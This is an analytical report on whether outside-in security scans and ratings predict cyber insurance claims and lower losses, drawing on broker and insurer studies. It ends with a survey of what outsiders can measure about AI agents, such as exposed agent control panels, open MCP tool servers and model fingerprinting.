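These two figures show how much revenue and industry add to a scan, but an insurer already knows a company's revenue and industry and needs to know how much the scan adds to them. Gallagher Re reports that the combined data ranked companies better than either kind alone, but it gives no relative risk for firmographic data alone. The scan would add little if that number were 6 and a great deal if it were 3.

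Some of the strongest outside-in signals in the 2024 study were not really measures of security. A company's number of internet addresses was the second-strongest predictor of claims, after revenue. It probably reflects how many machines an attacker can reach. It correlated surprisingly little with revenue, so it could help an insurer find large companies with few exposed machines. Claims were also more common, whatever a company's revenue, when Bitsight's staff had helped to draw up its network map than when the map was fully automated. This may be because Bitsight takes more care over companies that its customers ask about, and those companies may attract more attacks.

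Such rankings are also unstable. Patching cadence ranked second among the technographic signals, but thirteenth of sixteen in a list that included revenue and country. Gallagher Re warns that its model can divide importance among overlapping signals. A low rank is therefore poor evidence that a signal is useless.

### From claim rates to the loss ratio

The loss ratio is a better test of insurers' prices than the claim rate because it compares each group's claims with the premiums that group paid. Claim rates can differ widely even when an insurer already charges the risky companies enough, and in that case a scan that identifies the same companies does not improve its pricing.

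Gallagher Re estimated that removing the worst fifth of companies would have cut the portfolio's loss ratio by 16.35%. Let s be the worst fifth's share of the losses and p its share of the premium. After the insurer removes the group, 1 − s of the losses and 1 − p of the premium remain, so

(1 − s) / (1 − p) = 1 − 0.1635 = 0.8365

Gallagher Re doesn't report p. If the worst fifth paid a fifth of the premium, then

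s = 1 − 0.8365 × 0.8 = 0.33

The group would have produced about a third of the losses. Its loss ratio would have been 1.65 times the average (0.33 / 0.2), about twice that of everyone else (0.84 times the average).

If the same proportions held for the 1,000 retailers in the earlier example, who each pay $1,200 and together produce $800,000 of claims, the worst 200 would cost the insurer about $1,320 each and the other 800 about $670 each. The insurer would lose money on the 200 even before expenses. To have the same loss ratio on both groups, it would need to charge the 200 about $1,980 each and the 800 about $1,000 each.

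The result depends on what share of the premium the worst fifth paid. If it contained many large companies and paid 30%, its loss ratio would have been about 1.65 times that of the rest. Either way, the premiums did not fully account for the risk, even though the underwriters knew each company's revenue and industry. This is the best evidence so far that an outside-in scan can improve on the prices insurers charge.

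The figure is only one estimate, and Gallagher Re calls its financial analysis early. Gallagher Re's summary and the report in Carrier Management (2024) both put "up to" before the figure. The summary ties it to scan data alone, while the fuller account gives it after describing both models. If the figure came from the combined model, part of the gain may come from correcting how insurers had priced business facts, which they could do without a scan.

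Loss ratios also vary widely for other reasons. Among the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in the NAIC data, they ranged from 9% to 96% in 2024. A few large claims in the worst fifth could account for much of a 16% improvement, and Gallagher Re gives no margin of error for that figure.

A more direct test would start with a model that includes the premium, then add the scan. Moody's, which sells financial data on companies, used this design with an insurer's policies. Its first model contained only policy data, including premiums, and later versions added the insured company's industry, age, finances and probability of default. The same method would show how much of the information in a security rating the premium does not already reflect.

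### Single signals in insurers' own claims

Some insurers scan their own customers and publish results for particular products. Coalition, which sells cyber insurance together with security monitoring, found that in 2023 businesses with an internet-exposed Cisco ASA, a firewall that also lets employees connect remotely, were nearly five times as likely to make a claim. Businesses with similar devices made by Fortinet were twice as likely to claim. Those that exposed remote desktop, a service for operating a computer from a distance, without such a device to protect it were 2.5 times as likely. In a mid-year update to its *2024 Cyber Claims Report*, Coalition reported that businesses with exposed login panels were 3.1 times as likely to claim.

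These signals are easy to check, and some of the multiples are as large as the gap between Bitsight's best and worst bands. However, it isn't always clear which companies Coalition compared. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that businesses with exposed ASA devices were roughly two and a half times more likely to claim in 2021 and 2022, but doesn't name a comparison group. TechTarget reports that the comparison was with businesses that had other boundary devices, meaning firewalls and similar equipment at the edge of a network. The choice of comparison group matters because a company with any such device is probably larger than a company with none.

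The Fortinet figures do not match either. Woods and Seymour cite a relative risk of 3 from Coalition's 2023 report, while TechTarget reports that the figure had stayed at 2 since 2021. Without the underlying records, an outsider can't tell whether Coalition changed its method, its comparison group or something else.

At-Bay, another insurer that sells monitoring, has more recent results, which the news digest Briefly reported in *Next-gen firewalls, VPNs can increase security risks*. A VPN is an encrypted connection that employees use to reach their company's network. Between January 2024 and March 2025, At-Bay's customers with a VPN device on their own premises were 3.7 times more likely to suffer a ransomware attack. The figure was 6.8 for Cisco and Citrix devices and 5.8 for SonicWall's.

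Later events offered a rough test of this ranking. In the second half of 2025, the Akira ransomware gang attacked SonicWall devices on a large scale. According to At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), one in three of the company's ransomware claims in all of 2025 began with a SonicWall device. An insurer acting on the earlier figures would have been right to worry about SonicWall, but would have worried more about Cisco and Citrix.

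The relative risk implied by the "one in three" share of claims depends on how many of At-Bay's customers had SonicWall devices. It would be 4.5 if a tenth of customers had them, but 1 if a third did, in which case having a device would not predict a claim.

At-Bay's data also confirm that company size matters. In 2025, customers with revenue above $100 million filed claims 6.7 times as often as those below $25 million, and their average claim was 1.7 times as large, so their expected loss was about 11 times as high. A rating that only identified large companies would therefore appear to predict these claims very well.

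Some claims have little to do with security. About a third of At-Bay's third-party liability claims in 2025 arose under a California privacy law, mostly because of tracking tools on companies' websites. Anyone who visits a site can detect those tools, so an outside-in signal might predict these claims well, even for a company with excellent security.

Studies based on inside evidence report effects across a similar range. Woods and Seymour describe a 2023 study in which Marsh McLennan compared clients' questionnaires with their claims. Companies that did not harden their systems, for example by switching off services they did not need, were 5.58 times as likely to claim as those that did. Companies without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were only 1.44 times as likely to claim as those with it. Recamara's *Incident response planning linked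 to fewer cyber insurance claims* describes a later Marsh McLennan study, in which companies that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a material incident. Because Marsh McLennan tested questionnaires and ratings separately, it is hard to know how much a scan would add for an insurer that already has a completed questionnaire.

### Frequency without severity

Most of these studies examine whether a company made a claim, but not how much the claim cost. Gallagher Re planned in 2023 to test severity later that year, but its 2024 study still dealt mainly with frequency. The academic paper *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) covers only whether and how often incidents occur, because public data on losses are so limited. The paper suggests that modeling severity would require private records, such as insurers' claims.

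The expected loss depends on both the frequency and the size of claims, which can move in opposite directions. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that among Coalition's customers in 2025, claim frequency rose by 3% while the average claim fell by 19% to $116,000. The expected loss per customer therefore fell by about 17%.

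The cost of a cyberattack depends heavily on how the attacker gets in. At-Bay found that 52% of cyberattack claims in 2025 began with email and cost $109,000 on average. Another 24% began with remote access, such as a VPN, and cost $433,000 on average. Remote access thus accounted for about a quarter of these claims but roughly half of their cost. Remote access devices often face the internet, where outside-in scans can see them. A scan that predicts these claims may therefore be worth more to an insurer than their share of all claims suggests.

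A few very large losses make severity hard to predict. NetDiligence (2025), which collects cyber claims from insurers, found that large companies made up 2% of its dataset but over half of incident costs. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) puts the median annual loss from a breach at nearly $3 million, and the average among the largest tenth of losses in 2024 at more than $28 million. In a study of 375 incidents, the largest tenth would contain only about 37, which would leave very few in each rating band.

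Published averages can also be hard to reconcile. At-Bay gives an average of $508,000 for ransomware claims in 2025. It also reports that the third of ransomware claims that involved lost business averaged $510,000 and the rest averaged $168,000, which would make the overall average about $282,000. At-Bay does not explain the gap. Its severity figures include an estimate of how open claims will grow, and it may have applied that estimate to only one of the two sets of numbers.

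### Who ran the tests

Every company behind these claims studies had something to sell:

| Study | Source of the security data | Holder of the claims data | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh McLennan on Bitsight | Bitsight | Marsh McLennan | Bitsight sells the ratings, and Marsh McLennan sells insurance broking and advice |
| SecurityScorecard with Marsh McLennan | SecurityScorecard | Marsh McLennan | SecurityScorecard sells the ratings |
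| Gallagher Re, 2023 and 2024 | Bitsight | Gallagher Re | Gallagher Re sells a tool, TIDE, that uses scan data |
| Coalition | Its own scans | Coalition | Coalition sells insurance with monitoring |
| At-Bay | Its own scans and customers' answers | At-Bay | At-Bay sells insurance and a monitoring service that it recommends |

In their studies, the brokers Marsh McLennan and Gallagher Re did not let Bitsight see their claims data, so Bitsight could not choose which victims to count or adjust its ratings to fit them. Coalition and At-Bay each held both the scans and the claims, so they lacked this safeguard.

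This safeguard does not prevent selective publication. A rating firm has little reason to promote a study in which its ratings failed, and firms use the successful ones as sales material. Bitsight's chief executive said the Marsh McLennan study confirmed the value of the company's ratings, according to Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings*. FF News reported that SecurityScorecard cited its own study with Marsh McLennan when it promoted premium incentives with the insurance firm Measured.

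Woods and Seymour point out that none of the industry studies they reviewed went through conventional peer review, and that many omit details of their methods. They are somewhat reassured that the results favour routine work, such as patching, over commercial products. This is less reassuring for security ratings, which are themselves commercial products whose sellers benefit when patching cadence predicts claims.

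Outside researchers can't check how accurately the brokers matched companies to ratings, how many models they tried before choosing one, or whether the results would hold among companies of the same size. These checks require each company's rating, revenue, premium and claim payments, which the brokers and insurers keep private.

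## Whether acting on a rating lowers losses

If a scan finds a fault in a company's systems, the insurer can charge more or require the company to fix it. To charge more, the insurer only needs to know that companies with the fault tend to cost more in claims. Requiring a fix needs stronger evidence, because it lowers losses only if fixing the fault prevents them. The claims studies compared different companies and did not track a company's claims after it improved its score.

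In the earlier example of 1,000 retailers with refund agents, the careful half claim at a rate of 1% and the careless half at 3%. Suppose that 80% of the careful retailers and 20% of the careless ones keep their web servers patched, and that patching has no effect on refunds.

| Web server | Careful retailers | Careless retailers | Expected claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 400 | 100 | 7 | 1.4% |
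| Unpatched | 100 | 400 | 13 | 2.6% |

The insurer would be right to charge retailers with unpatched servers nearly twice as much. But if it made patching a condition of cover, 500 retailers would update their servers and there would still be 20 claims a year. The insurer would also lose the signal it used to set prices, since every server would be patched.

Patching probably does prevent losses from break-ins through the server itself. An insurer can therefore justify requiring patching in a cyber policy while using the same signal only to adjust the price of a policy for the agent.

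### When security looks harmful

In *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme (2021) propose a causal model in which threat, exposure and security jointly produce harm. Threat is how hard attackers try, exposure is how much a company has for them to attack, and security is how well the company defends it. Nobody can measure these three directly, so researchers use imperfect indicators, such as open ports or patching speed.

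A study that leaves out threat and exposure can get the effect of security backwards. In this invented example, heavy spending on security halves the risk for every company:

| | Companies that spend heavily | Their incident rate | Companies that spend little | Their incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often attacked | 400 | 10% | 100 | 20% |
| Rarely attacked | 100 | 1% | 400 | 2% |
| All | 500 | 8.2% | 500 | 5.6% |

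Overall, the companies that spend heavily on security have about one and a half times as many incidents, because the companies that attackers favour are the ones that buy protection. Woods and Böhme show that simple comparisons have produced this kind of spurious result for security spending and software updates. When studies account for threat and exposure, security explains a good deal of the difference in how often companies are compromised, especially if the study uses several indicators of security.

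Timing can cause the same mistake, because many companies buy security after an attack. Gandal, Moore and colleagues found this in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, which uses an Israeli government survey from 2020 and 2021. The survey was compulsory, and 81% of the 2,500 firms that received it responded. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents.

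To get around this, the researchers looked for something that had led some firms to adopt precautions before the year in question. They used a government directive on cyber defence from 2017. Of the 993 firms that knew about it, 384 said they had implemented it fully. These firms had an average of 15.8 of the 20 precautions in the survey, against 14.7 for the rest, and 42% of them had handled an incident in the past year, against 49%. A crude estimate of the effect divides one difference by the other:

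(42 − 49) / (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ −6 percentage points per extra precaution

The full analysis also adjusted for size, industry and use of cloud services, and the association stayed negative. For the riskiest large firms, adopting six basic precautions cut the estimated probability of an incident from 80% to 42%. These were strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor login, malware detection, software that the manufacturer still supports, and encryption. An outside scan can detect some outdated software on internet-facing machines, but most of these precautions are visible only from inside the firm.

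This is better causal evidence than any of the claims studies offer, but it assumes that the directive affected incidents only through the precautions the survey counted, which is hard to check. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign of a vigilant firm, and vigilant firms may avoid attacks in ways the survey didn't ask about. An "incident" also included attempts that the firm's security team had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm, so an insurer can't assume that claims would fall by as much as incidents.

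### Size and security among hosting providers

In *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017), Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues studied 1,259 companies that host many websites on shared servers. They scanned 442,684 of these sites for 15 indicators, such as outdated software and weak encryption, and combined the indicators into four measures of security effort. They counted how many of the sites each company hosted appeared on lists of phishing or malware pages in the second half of 2016.

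A provider's size alone explained 71% of the variance in this abuse, since a provider with a million sites will have more bad ones than a provider with a thousand. Adding the four security measures raised this to 74% for malware and 76% for phishing. Woods and Seymour, in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, say that tens of indicators added only 3%, but this overstates the number of indicators, and the 3% matches only the malware result.

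Security makes a large difference between hosting providers of the same size. In the same model, the best tenth of providers at keeping web applications secure had about a quarter as many phishing incidents as the worst tenth, at the same size. Size still dominates any prediction across the whole market because providers differ so much in size. The median provider hosted about 10,000 sites and the largest about 33 million.

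A signal that adds little to a forecast may still point to a repair worth making. So the small forecasting gain that Hu and colleagues found from Bitsight's scores does not show how much a company with a bad score would benefit from improving.

Single indicators were much less trustworthy. Providers with more outdated content management systems (the software that runs many websites, such as WordPress) had more phishing. But when Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues also accounted for how many sites used such a system, the relationship reversed, and more outdated software was associated with less phishing. Attackers seem to prefer sites with a content management system to plain pages, and only those sites can have an outdated one, which explains the first result. The second may come from an unmeasured difference between providers, so insurers should not treat it as a reason to tell customers to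 stop updating.

The researchers called this approach a dead end and instead treated their indicators as signs of effort. For example, hiding a program's version number may not stop an attacker, but an administrator who bothers to hide it has probably taken other steps that a scan can't detect. If an insurer required every customer to hide version numbers, customers might do so without taking those other steps.

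### Two odd predictors of claims

Gallagher Re's 2024 study contains two signals that could help set a price but wouldn't make sense as conditions of cover. One is an email security gateway, which filters a company's messages for malicious links and attachments. Companies were more likely to claim if a scan could detect a particular gateway. Gallagher Re suggests that a gateway visible from outside may be badly configured. If so, the company should fix the configuration, and removing the gateway would probably increase its risk. The study had fewer than 100 companies for some gateway products, so part of the pattern may be chance.

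The other signal, manual review of network maps by Bitsight's staff, is linked to claims. It could improve a forecast, but stopping the review wouldn't make a company safer.

These cases are easy to spot because the signals are clearly implausible causes of losses. A signal that seems a more plausible cause, such as a missing website security setting, could have the same weakness without anyone noticing.

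### Which controls have the best record

Woods and Seymour tried to rank security controls by how well they work. They extracted 128 statistical results from 18 studies of real organisations, 11 from industry and seven from universities. The studies measured different things, so Woods and Seymour compared each control's rank within its own study.

Attack-surface management ranked highest. It means reducing the ways an attacker can get in, such as by closing unneeded ports and switching off unneeded services. Patching cadence ranked second.

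Attack surface ranks first partly because it reflects company size. Woods and Seymour count the hosting study and Gallagher Re's finding that revenue predicts claims best as evidence that attack surface matters, but they acknowledge that a company can't shrink the part of its attack surface that comes from size without shrinking its business. The case for an insurance condition depends on the rest of the evidence, such as Marsh McLennan's finding that companies which hardened their systems made claims much less often.

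They also conclude that how a company implements a control, such as patching, matters more than whether it has the control. Computer Weekly's *Prioritise automated hardening over traditional cyber controls, says report* reports that companies in the Marsh McLennan study that fixed high-severity flaws within seven days had about half the risk of an incident, yet only 24% of companies did so. Patching the most severe flaws within the deadline helped less, probably because attackers exploit those flaws sooner. A condition that said only "the insured must patch its software" would not account for these differences. A deadline for every flaw would also waste effort, since attackers never exploit about 95% of known flaws.

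For this reason Woods and Seymour advise governments against mandating specific controls. They prefer that governments help organizations set priorities, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA does with its list of flaws under active attack. An insurer has more freedom than a government to require specific controls, because it can write a condition for one customer and change it at renewal.

None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, so the ranking mostly reflects correlations. It also favours controls that are easy to measure from outside. Woods and Seymour argue that a correlation deserves more trust when engineers understand the mechanism behind it. The mechanism is clear for patching, which closes a hole that criminals are known to use, but much less clear for an overall security rating, which mixes many signals.

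Both authors, Woods and Seymour, have ties to the insurer Coalition. Woods is a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh and a security researcher at Coalition, according to his Lawfare profile page, *Daniel Woods*. Pain and Romanosky list both him and Seymour under Coalition. The review declares no conflict of interest, although it uses Coalition's claims report as evidence and praises young insurers like Coalition for publishing such data.

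### The puzzle of multi-factor authentication

The review reports surprisingly different results for multi-factor authentication (MFA). A study of Microsoft accounts found that MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99%. A study of Google accounts found that prompts on a user's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted ones. But in Marsh McLennan's questionnaire study, MFA had the weakest effect of any control, with a relative risk of 1.44.

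Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may roll MFA out unevenly, so that an attacker needs only one unprotected account. But according to Computer Weekly, the figure of about 1.4 describes companies that said they used MFA for all sensitive data, remote logins and administrator accounts. Uneven rollout can explain the result only if many of those answers were wrong. They may have been, because MFA was among the controls insurers most often required, which gave applicants a reason to say yes.

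Another suggestion is that Marsh McLennan's clients are large and face more skilled attackers. A third is that companies with MFA differ from others in some unmeasured way. In a separate study of ransomware victims, 69% of those with MFA paid the ransom, against 81% of those without it, although MFA does nothing to restore lost data. MFA may therefore partly be a sign of a well-run company. That would make it look more effective at reducing claims than it is, which makes the puzzle harder to solve.

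Some of the gap may be simple arithmetic. A relative risk of 1.44 means that companies with MFA had about 31% fewer claims:

1 − 1 / 1.44 ≈ 0.31

This result is to be expected if stolen logins cause 31% of claims and MFA stops nearly all of them, because MFA would not prevent claims that start with an unpatched firewall or a deceived employee. A control can stop almost all attacks of one kind and still have a modest effect on an insurer's total claims.

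### What insurers do with scans

In 2023, 32 of the 34 insurers that Gallagher Re looked at used scan data, and 23 used it in underwriting. Insurers rarely used scans directly in pricing. One exception was Measured, which offered premium incentives tied to SecurityScorecard's ratings. Insurers more often used scans to decide whom to cover, how much to cover and when to warn a customer.

Some insurers refused to cover companies that exposed remote desktop to the internet. A refused company might close off that access, find a less demanding insurer or go without insurance, but only closing off the access lowers losses. Similarly, Gallagher Re estimates that removing the worst fifth of companies would cut the loss ratio by about 16%. The insurer would gain, but the removed companies would still suffer the attacks and have to pay for them themselves.

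The causal case for closing remote desktop is fairly strong, since criminals do enter that way. In Coalition's data, reported by Pain and Romanosky, 18% of ransomware claims in 2024 began with remote desktop software and 45% with a VPN. In 2023, Gallagher Re noticed that attackers were moving away from remote desktop, largely because companies had secured it. Insurers' refusals may have contributed to that. But the attackers may have found another way in, so total losses may have fallen by less than the remote desktop figures suggest.

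Insurers have also reduced the most they will pay for certain kinds of loss when a company scores badly on a particular risk vector. The company then bears more of such a loss itself, which gives it a reason to improve but does not directly prevent the loss.

Warnings sent during the policy have the clearest mechanism for preventing losses. When a serious flaw becomes public, the insurer scans its customers for the affected software and tells those who have it how to fix it. Even in the most effective programmes, fewer than 25% of customers actively responded, according to Gallagher Re. Some of the others may have fixed the flaw without replying, so the share who acted could be somewhat higher.

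More recent accounts describe more services but not much more use of scans in pricing. Pain and Romanosky's 2026 report summarises a study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, which used records from one of the largest US insurance brokers. Scores based on applicants' own questionnaire answers significantly predicted which applicants obtained cover, but outside security scores did not. Security scores also had no meaningful effect on small firms' premiums. Insurers mostly controlled their risk by capping the amount of cover, especially for large firms. The data end in 2022, so these practices may have changed since then.

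Insurers still refuse some applicants, though often because of evidence from inside the organization. Allianz turned away an airport that lacked MFA for remote access and had weak backups. An outside scan might have found the remote login page, but it would not have shown the state of the backups.

Coalition runs decoy computers to learn which flaws criminals are attacking, alerts customers who have those flaws, and has staff who help fix them. Insurers may also offer a lower deductible to customers who use such services. The incentive can easily be too small. Pain and Romanosky give the example of a company that would have to spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy with a $100,000 limit.

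In a 2024 survey by the insurer QBE, 32.5% of respondents were unaware of any free risk-management services in their policy. Other customers hesitate to make changes that would disrupt their work, or worry that what they tell the insurer will raise their next premium.

### Evidence that warnings and conditions reduce claims

Surveys give reasonable evidence that insurance changes what companies buy. In one by the security firm Sophos, 76% of companies said they had invested in their defences in order to apply for cover. In another, by Delinea, about 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Both firms sell security products, and neither survey shows that the purchases prevented losses.

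Pain and Romanosky also report individual successes. In March 2024, for example, insurers warned customers about a flaw in Citrix software and explained how to patch it. An author from Allianz says this enabled customers to reduce the threat of ransomware, but without a comparison group, no one can know how many would have patched the flaw anyway after reading about it elsewhere. The report's six case studies come from the insurer Resilience and were chosen because they went well.

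Ning's study offers an indirect test. He found no sign of moral hazard, as companies did not become riskier after they bought insurance, whether he measured risk by security scores or by incidents. The summary doesn't mention a fall in risk either, though one might expect a fall if insurers' conditions and warnings were working well. Some companies may also have relaxed their security while others improved theirs, so that the effects cancelled out.

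Loss ratios can't show whether acting on a rating lowers losses, because they change with prices as well as claims. The US cyber loss ratio rose to 53% in 2025, its highest level since the ransomware surge of the pandemic years, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). But prices were falling, and claims were shifting towards slower and more complicated disputes with third parties. A 10% price cut would raise a loss ratio from 50% to about 56% even if claims stayed the same, so the rise is not evidence that warnings failed.

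Policymakers also still can't compare security measures by how much they reduce harm, according to the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025).

An insurer could be tempted to compare the customers who acted on a warning with those who ignored it. This would exaggerate the benefit, because customers who answer their insurer's emails are probably more careful in other ways too. The fair comparison is between everyone who received the warning and a similar group who did not. The effect in the whole warned group is then

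reduction in claims = share who act because of the warning × reduction in risk for those who act

If 25% act and each of them halves its risk, claims in the warned group fall by 12.5%.

That saving is worthwhile but hard to detect. If 2% of companies claim each year, a randomised trial would need about 46,000 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Gallagher Re's largest study covered 62,000 companies in total. A trial limited to companies with a dangerous flaw would need about 8,500 in each group if 10% of them would otherwise claim.

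An insurer could send the usual warning email to every customer affected by a flaw, have an engineer also phone a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' claims. Withholding the warning from some customers would be hard to defend while criminals are exploiting the flaw.

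## What can be observed about an AI agent without its owner's help

Rating firms grade a company's network on about two dozen risk vectors. Nobody has settled on an equivalent list for AI agents, but researchers and scanning firms have recently published measurements that could form one. Insurers don't yet have the loss records to show whether any of these measurements predicts a claim.

### Exposed agents and tool servers

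The easiest agents to find are the ones people run themselves. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in January 2026, runs on its owner's machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Li says it can read email, manage calendars and run commands. Its owner controls it through a web page that only the same machine should be able to open. Many owners wanted to use it from anywhere, so they opened the page to the internet.

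Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes how the rating firm Bitsight scanned the entire internet once a day for OpenClaw's default port. It found more than 30,000 distinct instances between 27 January and 8 February 2026, then used its network maps to work out which organisations were running them. Technology companies had the most instances, but that category includes hosting firms, so it may also count hobbyists who rent servers. Bitsight also found instances in healthcare, finance, government and insurance. A rating firm could therefore add exposed agents to its risk vectors quickly, but it would still face the old problem of matching machines to owners.

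Other counts of the same software vary widely. Censys, which scans the internet and sells the data, found 21,639 instances on 31 January (*OpenClaw in the Wild*). SecurityScorecard found 40,214, but on only 28,663 internet addresses (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*). *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000 in late March. The latest Censys figure, published in October in Sabin's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), is just over 54,000 control panels. The March reports probably counted something different. An insurer wanting a base rate for exposure could get figures that differ by a factor of nine or more.

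The overall trend is clearer because Censys used its own scans throughout. It found nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running any of 44 AI products in July 2026, up 63% from October 2025.

Scanners can also look for the tools that agents use. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server gives any agent that connects a list of what it offers. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by Censys, describes a probe that reads these lists without using the tools. The probe found 12,520 such services on 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had started scanning for them only on 24 April, so much of the rise may come from finding services that were already online. Of the 12,520 services, 687 offered control of a computer system, such as running commands. Nine processed payments, and one of those advertised a tool called CreatePayment.

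If the retailer's refund agent used a payment tool like that on an open server, a stranger might be able to issue refunds without talking to the agent. But an announced tool may not work. Censys found a server named "prod-corp-mcp-server" that seemed to be leaking a company's access keys, and concluded that it was most likely a decoy meant to lure attackers.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked their results more carefully in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected 28,715 candidates from search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each one the greeting that opens an MCP session, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. About 41% of these offered their tools without any login. Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 of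 a company's customer records. A scan for missing logins would flag that server and the test servers in the same way.

Requiring a login protects a server but also prevents an underwriter from seeing its tools. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to contact 179 servers listed in two public registries. Only 76 were reachable, and 63 of those required a login before they would list their tools. The requirement mostly depended on the host, with 53 of 56 servers on one commercial platform requiring a login, compared with 10 of 20 elsewhere. A login requirement may therefore reveal more about the hosting platform than about the operator's care.

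Outsiders usually can't tell how secure a login is, even when they can see that one exists. OpenClaw requires a password or token for remote access, but Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a". An outsider would have to guess passwords to discover this, which is an attack.

Exposure matters mainly for losses that begin with a break-in and has little bearing on an agent that misreads the returns policy. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurance firm Armilla AI, told Reuters that the harder cases for cyber policies have no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorised access (*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, Claims Journal, 2026). The refund agent could easily cause such a loss. It also runs on the software company's systems, so a scan of the retailer's network might find only a chat window on the website.

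### The model and its version

An outsider can sometimes identify the model behind a chat window. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes an earlier tool, LLMmap, that sends an application eight prepared messages and uses a trained classifier to identify the model and version from the replies. Another method uses the actions and timings that a website records to identify which of 14 models a browsing agent is using.

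These methods work only from replies and behaviour, which vary from one run to the next. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that such methods are considerably less reliable than methods that can access the model's internals. A provider can also disguise one model as another, a risk that *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) examines.

Correctly identifying an agent's model could help an insurer, because models differ in how often they make mistakes or obey a fraudster's instructions. But most agents use one of very few model families. If nearly every retailer's agent runs on GPT, Claude or Gemini, an insurer can use the model's name to sort 1,000 retailers into only about three groups. Retailers within each group have given the model different instructions and powers.

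### What developers publish

The AI Agent Index is the most systematic record of public information about agents. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) published the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, and found that developers explained what their agents could do but revealed little about safety. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) narrowed the list to 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and tried to fill in 45 fields for each. They used websites, documentation and demonstrations, but did not test the agents. They also emailed the developers for corrections, and only four replied with substantive comments.

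Eight of the fields concern safety, evaluation and impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them. The gaps were largest among agents for businesses, the sort a retailer might buy:

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
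| Chat agents | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on safety tests) that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it. But 18 had a bug bounty or another formal way for outsiders to report flaws. This is easy to check and might be a reasonable sign that the developer is careful.

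A missing document is weak evidence of a dangerous agent, because large AI companies have staff to write system cards and small software companies may not. The index also selects for prominent agents, so the retailer's supplier probably isn't in it.

A bigger problem for pricing is that every customer of a product shares the same documentation. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the agents in the index, lets a business decide whether actions need a person's approval. Approval is the default, but agents that start automatically can work without it. People outside the business can read about this option but can't see which setting the business chose. Such disclosures might help an insurer compare products, but they can't show which businesses use Breeze carefully.

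### Tests from outside

An insurer could also learn about an agent by testing it. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested MCP servers in July 2026 with a program that had 34 kinds of test. Padilla confirmed 640 servers from eleven sources of candidates, tested 414 of them, and found 68 flaws worth reporting. Some let an outsider run database commands. Others could only be detected indirectly. For example, one server normally replied in 0.3 seconds but took 11.9 seconds when the program asked it to fetch an internal address, which suggested that it had tried to fetch it.

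Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard system for logging in and granting limited access. In the larger survey by Zhou and colleagues, about 70% lacked it. Servers that require a login are harder to test, so a sample of tested servers probably makes servers as a whole look worse than they are.

A test also has to distinguish between operators. Zhou and colleagues examined 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Checking only whether a server has a login flaw would therefore not distinguish between these servers, although the number or severity of the flaws might.

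Sending attack-like requests to a company's server without permission could break the law, so an insurer would probably have to ask first. An ordinary conversation with the refund agent is safer. A test shopper can ask about the returns policy, or buy something and send it back. The trouble is that costly mistakes can be rare. Suppose the agent wrongly grants one refund request in 500. The chance that 300 test requests reveal no mistake is

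(1 − 1/500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The agent would pass more often than not, and then make about 100 mistakes over 50,000 real requests. A short test can catch an agent that constantly invents policies, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. Its results are also valid only if the agent treats test shoppers like everyone else.

### How quickly flaws get fixed

Patching cadence was one of the strongest scan signals in the studies of cyber claims, which is a reason to measure it for agents too. Outsiders can at least see old versions of the software that agents use. In the Censys data that Sabin reports, about 77,000 of the 114,000 internet-facing copies of n8n, a program that connects AI agents to other software, were running versions with a recently disclosed critical flaw. Censys did not establish that attackers could exploit those copies.

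To measure speed, an outsider has to watch the same machine over time. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this with Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own machine. Ollama doesn't carry out tasks by itself, but people expose it to the internet much as they expose agents. They scanned for it daily for a year and recorded its version number at 152,137 internet addresses.

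The researchers followed individual Ollama server addresses across five security fixes. By the end of the study, at most 2.9% of the outdated ones had upgraded, and between 30% and 65% had vanished. One of the fixes was for a flaw that let strangers bypass the login. In the two months after its release, the share of servers on older versions fell from 61% to 41%, largely because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software.

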